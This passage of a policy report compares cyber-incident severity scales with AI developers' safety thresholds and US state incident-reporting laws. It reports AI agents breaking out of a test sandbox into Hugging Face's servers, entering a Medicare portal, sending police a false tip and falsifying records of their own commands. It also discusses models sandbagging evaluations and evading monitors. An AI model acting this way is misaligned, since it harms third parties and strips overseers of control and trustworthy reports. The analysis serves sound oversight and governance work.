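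| 4 | Substantial incident | Serious impact on a medium-sized organisation | The NCSC or the police |
| 5 | Moderate incident | Serious impact on a small organisation | The police |
| 6 | Localised incident | Serious impact on an individual | Local police, or automated advice |

This is quicker to apply than eight weighted answers, because responders normally know on the first day who the victim is. But the victim's size can be a poor guide to the damage. An attack on a ten-person firm whose software runs in every hospital could initially be graded Category 5 when it should be Category 2.

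The categories partly allow for this. An attack that only poses a considerable risk to an organisation can also be graded, usually one category lower than an attack that has a serious impact on it. For example, an attack that poses a considerable risk to essential services is Category 3.

The NCSC's incident team received 1,957 reports of cyberattacks in 2024 and judged that 430 incidents needed its support, up from 371 the year before (IT Brew, 2025). The centre's 2025 annual review gives a similar total, 429, for the year to August, but 204 of those incidents were in the top three categories, up from 89 a year earlier, and 18 were "highly significant".

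The number of serious incidents had therefore more than doubled while the total stayed flat. Attacks on large organisations may have become much more damaging, or NCSC staff may have started grading similar attacks more severely. The counts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so anyone using severity grades to follow a trend also needs to know how consistently people assign them.

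The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body that began work publicly in February 2025, grades only large events with a wide effect on the British economy. Its scale runs from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. According to IT Brew, scores are based on factors such as the affected population and the financial impact. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, chairs the technical committee.

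The centre graded the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover as Category 3. It estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, including suppliers and dealers. Most of the loss came from halted production. The carmaker shut down its systems at the start of September, and the centre published its grade in late October.

A grade that arrives after seven weeks can help insurers, and officials deciding what to prepare for, but it comes too late to help the people fighting the attack. The delay lets the centre count losses that nobody could have known on the first day.

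Earlier in 2025 the centre had graded the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op as a single Category 2 event. Grading them separately could have produced lower grades. Under the American schema, a group of related cyber incidents, such as a campaign of a hundred small break-ins, can also be "significant" even if none would be alone. OSCE notes that analysts also assess whether incidents are connected.

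### Figures and deadlines in European law

The European Union's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive of 2022, sets only one threshold, above which an incident is "significant" and the organisation must report it. An incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption to services or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to other people.

"Severe" and "considerable" leave much to judgement. For cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces and some other digital businesses, the European Commission replaced part of that judgement with figures in an implementing regulation of October 2024. An incident at one of these companies is significant if it meets any one of several tests, including these:

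- It has caused or could cause a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower.
- It has caused or could cause a death or considerable damage to someone's health.
- An intruder, probably a malicious one, has gained access that could severely disrupt operations.
- For a cloud provider, a service has been completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes.
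- For a cloud provider, a service has been limited for more than an hour for over 5% of its users in the EU or over a million of them, whichever number is smaller.

The "whichever is lower" rule makes the money test much stricter for small firms. A company with a turnover of €4 million has to report a loss above €200,000, while the threshold for one with a turnover of €4 billion is €500,000. The regulation also counts repeated incidents as one significant incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the money test.

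The downtime tests require only a clock, and the user tests require little more than an accurate customer count. The tests will sometimes give silly results near their thresholds. For example, a 31-minute outage on a quiet Sunday counts, but a 29-minute outage during an election doesn't unless it meets another test. This flaw is probably worth accepting because an engineer can apply the rule at any hour without legal advice.

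NIS2 also requires reporting in stages. The organisation sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, stating whether it suspects a malicious act or effects in other countries. Within 72 hours, it sends a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and impact. It sends a final report, including the likely root cause, within a month of that notification. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead, and the final report after it has dealt with the incident.

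The United States has been trying to introduce a comparable duty for companies. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, and CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024 but missed an October 2025 deadline to finish them. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Many commenters on the proposal had wanted a narrower scope and a lighter burden.

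Once the rule takes effect, the operators it covers will have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The 72 hours start when the operator reasonably believes that the incident occurred, so it can't postpone the deadline by waiting for certainty, although it can still argue about when its belief became reasonable. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, and everyone else can do so voluntarily.

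### Scores for flaws, not events

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the source of the best-known number in cybersecurity, rates flaws in software or hardware from 0 to 10, but it doesn't grade incidents. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, the basic score assumes a reasonable worst case, in which an attacker exploits the flaw and no protections are in place. Users can then refine the score for their own circumstances.

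CVSS is closer to a capability threshold for AI models than to a scale of incident severity. A flaw rated 9.8 does no harm in a server that nobody has switched on. The gang in the hospital example needed only a stolen password, so its attack might have involved no scored flaw. A report that an AI agent "exploited a 9.8 vulnerability" describes how the agent got in, but not how much damage it did.

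CVSS is nevertheless useful as a test of how reliably people apply a scoring scheme, because different people often score the same flaw.

### How consistently people grade

NIST compares its own CVSS scores with those that other organisations assign. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)* (2025) appears to show that the two agencies' values matched 87.5% of the time in September 2025. For one flaw, they agreed on seven of the eight values but disagreed about whether an attack could affect more than the vulnerable component.

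These are specialists choosing between a few defined options, with the flaw in front of them and no emergency under way, so this is probably close to the best one can expect. A difference in one value out of eight can also change the final score.

Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, found much less agreement. They asked 196 people who use CVSS to score common types of flaw, and later asked 59 of them to score the same flaws again. Of the 59, 68% changed at least some of their severity ratings, so different people's ratings are also unlikely to match.

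Comparable tests of incident scales are hard to find. Conard (2024), in *Quantifying the Severity of a Cybersecurity Incident for Incident Reporting*, raises the more basic problem that organisations don't collect or report incident data in a standard way, and that authorities often demand data without clear plans for using it. Conard proposes another scale, based on those for natural disasters and public health, which gives each reporting organisation a single score and combines these into one score for the whole incident.

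Practitioners also complain that colleagues negotiate an incident's severity when they should be dealing with the problem. Em Ruppe, who directs incident response at the financial company Chime, addresses teams that settle disputes about severity during an incident and may not know how their severity levels differ in the conference talk *What Is Incident Severity, but a Lie Agreed Upon?* (QCon San Francisco, 2026).

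Such arguments arise partly because most of these schemes attach actions to their levels, such as forming a federal group, sending in the NCSC or notifying a regulator. These actions make the levels useful, but they also give a manager who doesn't want to wake the chief executive a reason to call a Level 3 incident a Level 2. People then argue about the facts of the incident when they actually disagree about how to respond.

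The cyber schemes limit this problem partly by relying heavily on effects that people can observe or estimate early, such as which services are down, how many users have lost access and how long recovery will take. This leaves less room for argument. The schemes also mostly grade damage to the target, without requiring anyone to settle the source or the motive first. NIS2's test for an intrusion requires only that it is probably malicious.

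They also make the first grade provisional. A responder who knows on Tuesday that the hospital's 58 can become a 72 on Thursday has less reason to dispute it. A wrong first grade also does less harm, provided that somebody revises it.

Finally, the most urgent duty can be the same at every level. A federal agency has one hour to report a potential compromise of its systems whether it expects a Level 1 or a Level 5, so its staff have nothing to gain by debating the level before they report.

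## Thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

Frontier developers also publish their own thresholds, in documents usually called safety frameworks. Most of these thresholds concern what a model can do. The developer describes a dangerous ability in advance, tests new models for it, and adds safeguards if a model has or might have it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer may delay the release or stop training.

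OpenAI went through these steps with its model Astra in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after several days of tests it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. After more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the decision required stronger safeguards.

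OpenAI could decide this even if no agent had disobeyed anyone. Claude Haiku 4.5, on the other hand, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, which required no dangerous ability. OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding. That is reasonable for a company choosing safeguards before a release, but far too slow for one whose agent is loose in somebody else's servers.

### Anthropic's thresholds for sabotage and research

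Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and the other two are relevant to loss of control.

Anthropic's threshold closest to loss of control is for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. A system reaches it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a "moderate capacity" for pursuing goals on its own and for subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic is mainly concerned that AI systems inside AI companies might interfere with the training of their successors or with evidence about their own safety.

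Because access and reliance count, a company can cross this threshold without training a new model. For example, if it gave an existing model the passwords to its training systems, the model could do far more damage even though its abilities had not changed, and tests of ability alone would not detect the added risk.

Anthropic's main obligation at this threshold is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers what its models can do, how they tend to behave, how it monitors them and how large the overall risk is. It also recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee that it will.

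Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks the argument into claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely. Ortega's proposed rule, under which any event that weakens a safety claim counts as an incident, would fit this structure well. For instance, when Anthropic decided in September that Mythos 5 had behaved in a misaligned way, the rule would have required someone to check whether the claim about known misalignment still held. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no such rule.

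The other relevant threshold concerns AI that automates research, especially research on AI itself. Anthropic considers it met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. In the second case, automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

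"Double" here means fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Because progress compounds, two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold would be a gain of about 81 times in a year, not 18.

Research automation matters for control because AI systems might then be doing much of the analysis that risk assessments rely on. Anthropic warns that developers would have to consider whether AI systems had manipulated key evidence. Claude already has a small part in this work, since it reviews the risk assessment in a section of the August report.

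Once a model crosses the research threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats, among other measures. It must also obtain an outside review of any Risk Report from which it has removed information that readers would need to judge the risk. It does not have to stop. Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations:

- **It is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It then waits until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
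- **Its competitors are all careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It then waits until it matches their standard.

Neither promise applies if even one competitor with a comparable model is careless. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing voluntarily.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy was stricter. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, reports that the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped the unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. That may be right, but the change means that whether a model requires a delay can depend on what a rival does,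 even if the model's abilities have not changed.

Anthropic declared the research threshold met in a stock market filing on 10 November 2026, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based the finding on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both findings can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. A company can therefore declare a capability threshold met on a forecast alone, before any of its models meets it.

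### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's own approach to severe risks and was the basis for the Astra decision. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. The second framework has an explicit category for loss of control.

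OpenAI defines the category in almost the same words as the EU code, but adds two examples: a model that evades the controls of its developer or user, and conduct by a model that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The break-in at Hugging Face fits the first example, since the agents got past OpenAI's barriers. It fits the second less clearly, because computer intrusion is not on the list of crimes, although downloading four private code repositories might count as theft.

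OpenAI's framework covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The dollar figure is close to the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues place the bottom of a "Bounded" loss of control. Nothing that agents are known to have done in 2026 caused damage near either amount. OpenAI uses its figures to decide which risks to assess in advance, so they don't help an engineer who has just found an agent on the open internet.

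OpenAI then grades models in three tiers.

| Tier | Skill at work | Ability to escape oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but falls short of human experts | Deceives only in narrow tests with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Can reliably evade many kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
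| 3 | Beats the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect an escape from human control or rule one out |

The table contains no numbers, and each tier combines two abilities. OpenAI does not specify which tier a model would belong to if it worked like an expert but was poor at deception, or the reverse. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, apart from the risks of AI improving itself.

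A company places a model in a tier by testing and monitoring it, but a Tier 3 model is by definition one that monitoring can't be relied on to catch. Such a model could do badly on tests on purpose and look like Tier 1. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has sometimes assumed that a model crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. For loss of control, it would have to rely mostly on that precaution.

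OpenAI does not attach a list of safeguards to each tier either. It decides whether a model has reached a threshold by making a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Separately, it assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and if that risk is too high, it does not deploy the model until it has added more safeguards.

### Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Microsoft

Four other large developers published frameworks in 2025, with very different approaches to control. The table describes those versions, and the companies may have changed the wording since.

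| Framework | Threshold closest to loss of control | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | A model understands its situation and acts stealthily enough that it might undermine human control. At a second level, it might do so even while people monitor its reasoning | Automated monitoring of the model's reasoning at the first level, with further research needed for the second |
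| xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | A dishonesty rate of 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK | xAI aims to stay below this rate as a condition of deployment |
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | None. It covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons | Meta stops development if a model reaches the highest risk level in those areas |
| Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | A model completes expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research | Microsoft pauses if it cannot reduce the risk enough |

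Google DeepMind's two levels resemble OpenAI's upper tiers and are also hard to apply to models that can hide their capabilities.

xAI's number is the only one in the table, and it shows what can go wrong with numbers. MASK measures how often a model under pressure makes statements that contradict its own beliefs, as far as researchers can establish them by asking in neutral conditions. A model that lied in 49% of the tests would pass. Honesty is also only loosely related to control. Mythos 5 entered a stranger's database without concealing anything, so it might have scored well on honesty that same day.

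### What the frameworks require after an incident

Anthropic's policy has no severity scale for incidents. It does not specify when an agent's behaviour requires work to stop, or whom Anthropic should notify outside the company and how quickly. The closest provision is a procedure for staff to report breaches of the policy. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it promptly tells its board and may also tell the public. This procedure would not apply if an agent broke into another firm's servers without anyone at Anthropic having breached the policy.

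Anthropic says it keeps the policy focused on catastrophic risks and deals with legal requirements in separate documents. It may well have detailed incident rules elsewhere, but outsiders who read only its main framework would not learn what they are.

OpenAI publishes more detail in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan with procedures for deciding whether an event is a safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams to notify. OpenAI may learn of possible incidents through automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators or the press. Response teams then investigate the cause, scope and impact, and contain the incident if necessary. Finally, the company decides whether it must report the incident to an authority or should tell others voluntarily.

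The framework does not specify its severity levels, who must be told of a severe incident, or the level at which a run must stop. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether OpenAI followed its plan in July 2026. The plan was already in place by then, since the company had described it publicly on 28 May.

OpenAI also has a separate response plan for cybersecurity incidents, so someone has to decide whether to use one plan or both. When agents exploited the test environment in early July, OpenAI's leaders opened only a security incident. It is unclear how much this contributed to what followed, but a security team will naturally try to find the vulnerability the agents used, while a safety team would be more likely to ask why they were looking for one. A simple rule would be to open both kinds of incident whenever an agent causes a breach.

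xAI's 2025 framework includes something closer to an emergency procedure. If the company learned of an imminent threat of serious harm, including loss of control, it would notify law enforcement and might shut down the system concerned until it had a more targeted response. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model reaches a threshold and poses a material risk to public safety that the company has not reduced. That threshold depends on what the model can do, so an incident with a less capable model would not trigger the commitment.

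### What changed after the incidents of 2026

OpenAI responded within weeks. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that the company paused some of its most advanced training in August, after the break-in at Hugging Face and the first warning about Astra. It also began rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. That is substantial for a company short of computing power, and it is a better sign that OpenAI is serious than new wording in the framework.

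The Australian case was mainly a failure to detect the breach and then to report it. According to *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026), the agent entered the Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the government 30 days after that. Better monitoring might have shortened the first delay, while shortening the second required only a rule about whom to notify and when.

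In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI promised to help develop practical ways for developers and governments to identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour by AI, whether malicious or unintentional. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described new internal measures to an Australian parliamentary committee in October, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. By 18 November, OpenAI had included incident response and disclosure in its public overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, along with isolated test environments and monitoring of models that its staff use.

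Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October, when it disclosed the visa applications and other unintended actions. These events stopped at least one kind of work, but the company made the decision months after the first of them, and nothing in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had required it. A rule written beforehand could have triggered the suspension in July, when Anthropic disclosed its models' first three intrusions.

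In November, Anthropic made further changes that were not a response to an incident, though they are easy to mistake for one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off the main training of its next model until at least January. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company must also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors.

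The delay was a precaution about the pace of progress. Faisal quotes Amodei as writing that it "was not due to any safety or security incidents". A government or rival that saw a leading developer stop training might reasonably suspect that something had gone badly wrong, so Amodei's explicit denial was useful. Companies that pause for either reason should probably say which one applies.

### Vague, self-assessed and revisable

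Critics object that the thresholds are vague, that companies judge for themselves whether they have crossed them, and that companies can rewrite them at any time.

The wording is vague enough that two careful people could easily disagree about whether a model has a "moderate capacity" for subterfuge. The requirements for safeguards can be vague too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, welcomes the framework's attention to misalignment inside the company but objects that it mostly doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The critique concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

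METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) provides some outside evidence on self-assessment. The evaluators, who had extensive access to non-public data, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, although METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

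The disagreement shows that informed people can draw different conclusions from much the same evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold. It doesn't show that Anthropic behaved recklessly, because the dispute is about the threshold and not about immediate danger. METR published on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it was assessing. An outside review that slow can correct a company's judgement about a model, but it could not help anyone decide whether to declare an incident.

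Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to that of employees. This might be faster, and Anthropic has begun working with some. If these evaluators could also read incident logs and contact an authority themselves, they could be useful for declaring a loss of control as well as for assessing thresholds.

Internal assessors can be vulnerable to reorganisation. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, the public has no independent way to find out how many people now do this work.

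Companies do rewrite their thresholds, as critics charge. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and changed its definition of the research threshold twice in that time. In July it clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace of progress steady.

In October 2024 Anthropic made an earlier change that matters more for loss of control. Its first policy had required stronger safeguards for any model that reached a threshold for replicating and adapting on its own. Anthropic turned that threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt further evaluation and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would no longer automatically require them, because Anthropic had decided that the abilities it had described did not justify them. The change loosened the rule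 for an ability central to most accounts of how people might lose control of AI, though Anthropic's judgement may have been sound for the models of the time.

Developers answer that the science is too immature for fixed tests. Anthropic found that tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or raise alarms well short of real danger, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each in advance. In 2024 it admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. More flexible judgement hasn't solved the problem. In February 2026, Anthropic conceded that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

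Nobody knows which test score indicates that a model could escape human control, and xAI's limit on dishonesty shows the risk of choosing a number because it is easy to measure. A company that openly revises its capability thresholds and records each change is probably doing better than one that keeps a precise but meaningless figure.

Developers can make specific commitments about incidents without waiting for advances in the science of evaluation. For example, a developer can promise to stop a run when an agent reaches the internet without permission, or to phone the owner of a breached system within a day. Cybersecurity teams already work to deadlines like these with incomplete facts. Developers could publish their severity levels and deadlines now, and outsiders could check whether the developers kept to them.

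## Reporting triggers in United States law and policy

California can enforce such a promise once a large developer has written it into its safety framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework and comply with it. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but the law lets the company decide what those procedures are. A developer that promises to phone victims within a day therefore takes on a legal risk that a competitor with a vaguer framework avoids.

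SB 53 also imposes a reporting duty that applies regardless of what a company has promised. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, impose the same duty with the same trigger. The three laws differ mainly in their deadlines, their penalties and who receives the reports.

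### The critical safety incident

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which is any of the following:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out without authorisation, and this "results in death or bodily injury". (The weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.)
2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
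3. There is a "loss of control" of a frontier model, and someone dies or is physically injured as a result.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion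 or theft if a person did it. A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage.

None of the three laws defines "loss of control". This usually makes no difference, because an event without an injury fails the third test under any definition. But suppose an agent reschedules a hospital's operations without instruction and the delay injures one patient. The developer's lawyers could defend either answer on whether the staff had lost control of the agent. They arguably had under the EU code's definition, but not under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because they could easily switch the agent off.

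The severity threshold is low, since one injury is enough, but the injury must have occurred, so the stray copy on the foreign cloud provider's servers would not be reportable under the first three tests however long it ran. It would meet the fourth only if it had deceived its developer in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk.

The duty also covers only frontier models, which the laws define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If a developer trains an equally capable model with fewer operations, California and Illinois encourage but do not require it to report incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) objects that a computing threshold cannot account for agents, whose risk depends on their autonomy, their tools and the setting in which people use them. The paper cites University of Toronto researchers who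 showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a worm (a program that spreads from device to device) that adapted its strategy as it spread. If such a worm escaped and injured someone, these laws would not require anyone to report it unless the model behind it exceeded the threshold.

### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
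|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that it occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours from learning such facts |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same |
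| Normal recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Maximum fine for failing to report | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| First yearly summary due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

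Every frontier developer has to report, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue face these fines. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

The 24-hour rule has an odd gap because it applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but most critical safety incidents, by definition, have already hurt someone. On a literal reading, a developer that sees its agent about to cut off a hospital's oxygen supply doesn't have to report it under this rule until a patient is injured, unless the agent has also deceived the developer. A sensible company would call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to.

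California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the critical safety incident. A company that knows what its agent did but has not concluded that the event meets the definition could argue that it has not yet discovered one. New York and Illinois leave less room for this argument because their 72-hour periods begin once the developer knows enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

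None of these deadlines requires a company to look for incidents. According to Hoefer, the model sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic detected the tip, when none of the deadlines could have begun.

### The Hugging Face incident, test by test

Arnold and Llerena compared the break-in at Hugging Face with the four tests within days of OpenAI's announcement. They ruled out the first three because each requires actual harm of a kind that had not occurred. Nobody had been injured. The definition of catastrophic risk does include the agents' conduct, because they carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, but the damage was far below $1 billion.

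The fourth test has several conditions. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, because they bypassed its restrictions and tried to complete its evaluation with stolen information. But in July, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide this. The case for deception became stronger in late August, when the outside investigators reported that agents had falsified records of their own commands.

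SB 53's next condition is that the deception occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and Arnold and Llerena consider this condition arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interpreted the exclusion more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

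They found increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy. An agent that can hack on its own could do more harm, but so could most models whose abilities improve, and this incident was far from causing mass injury or destruction. Whether it meets the condition depends largely on how one reads "demonstrates materially increased". If the break-in itself had to make a catastrophe more likely, the condition probably fails. But about 700 agents joined an attack nobody had ordered, so the condition may well be met if the break-in only had to reveal a larger risk than people had assumed.

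Arnold and Llerena concluded that it was unclear how the law applied. But Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later said that the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Snow gave this answer about two weeks before the investigators published their findings on falsified records, so he did not have the best evidence about deception. The findings might not have changed his mind, since the condition about catastrophic risk would still have had to be met. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation into the hack.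 According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout by an AI agent had clearly met the states' definition as of 30 November.

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, a day after it connected its agents with the break-in, and a spokesperson said it had also contacted law enforcement and other authorities. A shorter deadline would not have helped in this case, because OpenAI acted faster than even the 72-hour rule would have required.

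### Needing the answer before the report

If OpenAI's staff had applied the fourth test on 20 July, they would have had to decide whether their agents had deceived the company and whether the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Outside investigators with access to the transcripts took until late August to publish an account of the agents' behaviour, and that account still did not establish how likely a worse incident was.

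Arnold and Llerena object that the developer owes a report only if an event is already known to have involved deception or to point to a larger danger, which is what the state wants the report to help it find out. While this is unknown, the developer can stay silent, and officials lack the information they would need to ask better questions.

All three laws also require the developer to explain in its report why the incident qualifies as critical, so a company can't just notify the state that something strange has happened and leave officials to classify it.

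Apart from those reasons, the states ask only for the date, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would still not know about the Hugging Face incident, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what incentives the agents had and whether there had been earlier warnings. They want agencies to have the power to investigate as well as receive reports.

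The "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois removes part of the circularity, because a developer does not need proof before reporting and can amend its report later. The standard helps more when the facts are in doubt, such as whether an agent's actions caused a patient's injury, than when everyone knows what the agent did but disagrees about whether the risk has "materially increased".

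Large developers must also send the states summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. A summary might mention an incident that was not reportable by itself, but only if the company had assessed the risk and thought the incident worth including.

The trigger also fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that reporting should keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", but an emerging risk has usually not yet killed or injured anyone.

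### How the trigger could change

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, set a lower trigger. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it covered events such as autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, or unauthorised access to a model's weights, if they suggested that the model could cause critical harm. An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 brought the key definitions closer to California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face would have fitted the original wording much better, although somebody would still have had to judge whether it suggested critical harm.

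In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger California bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but since the break-in they have called for strengthening SB 53.

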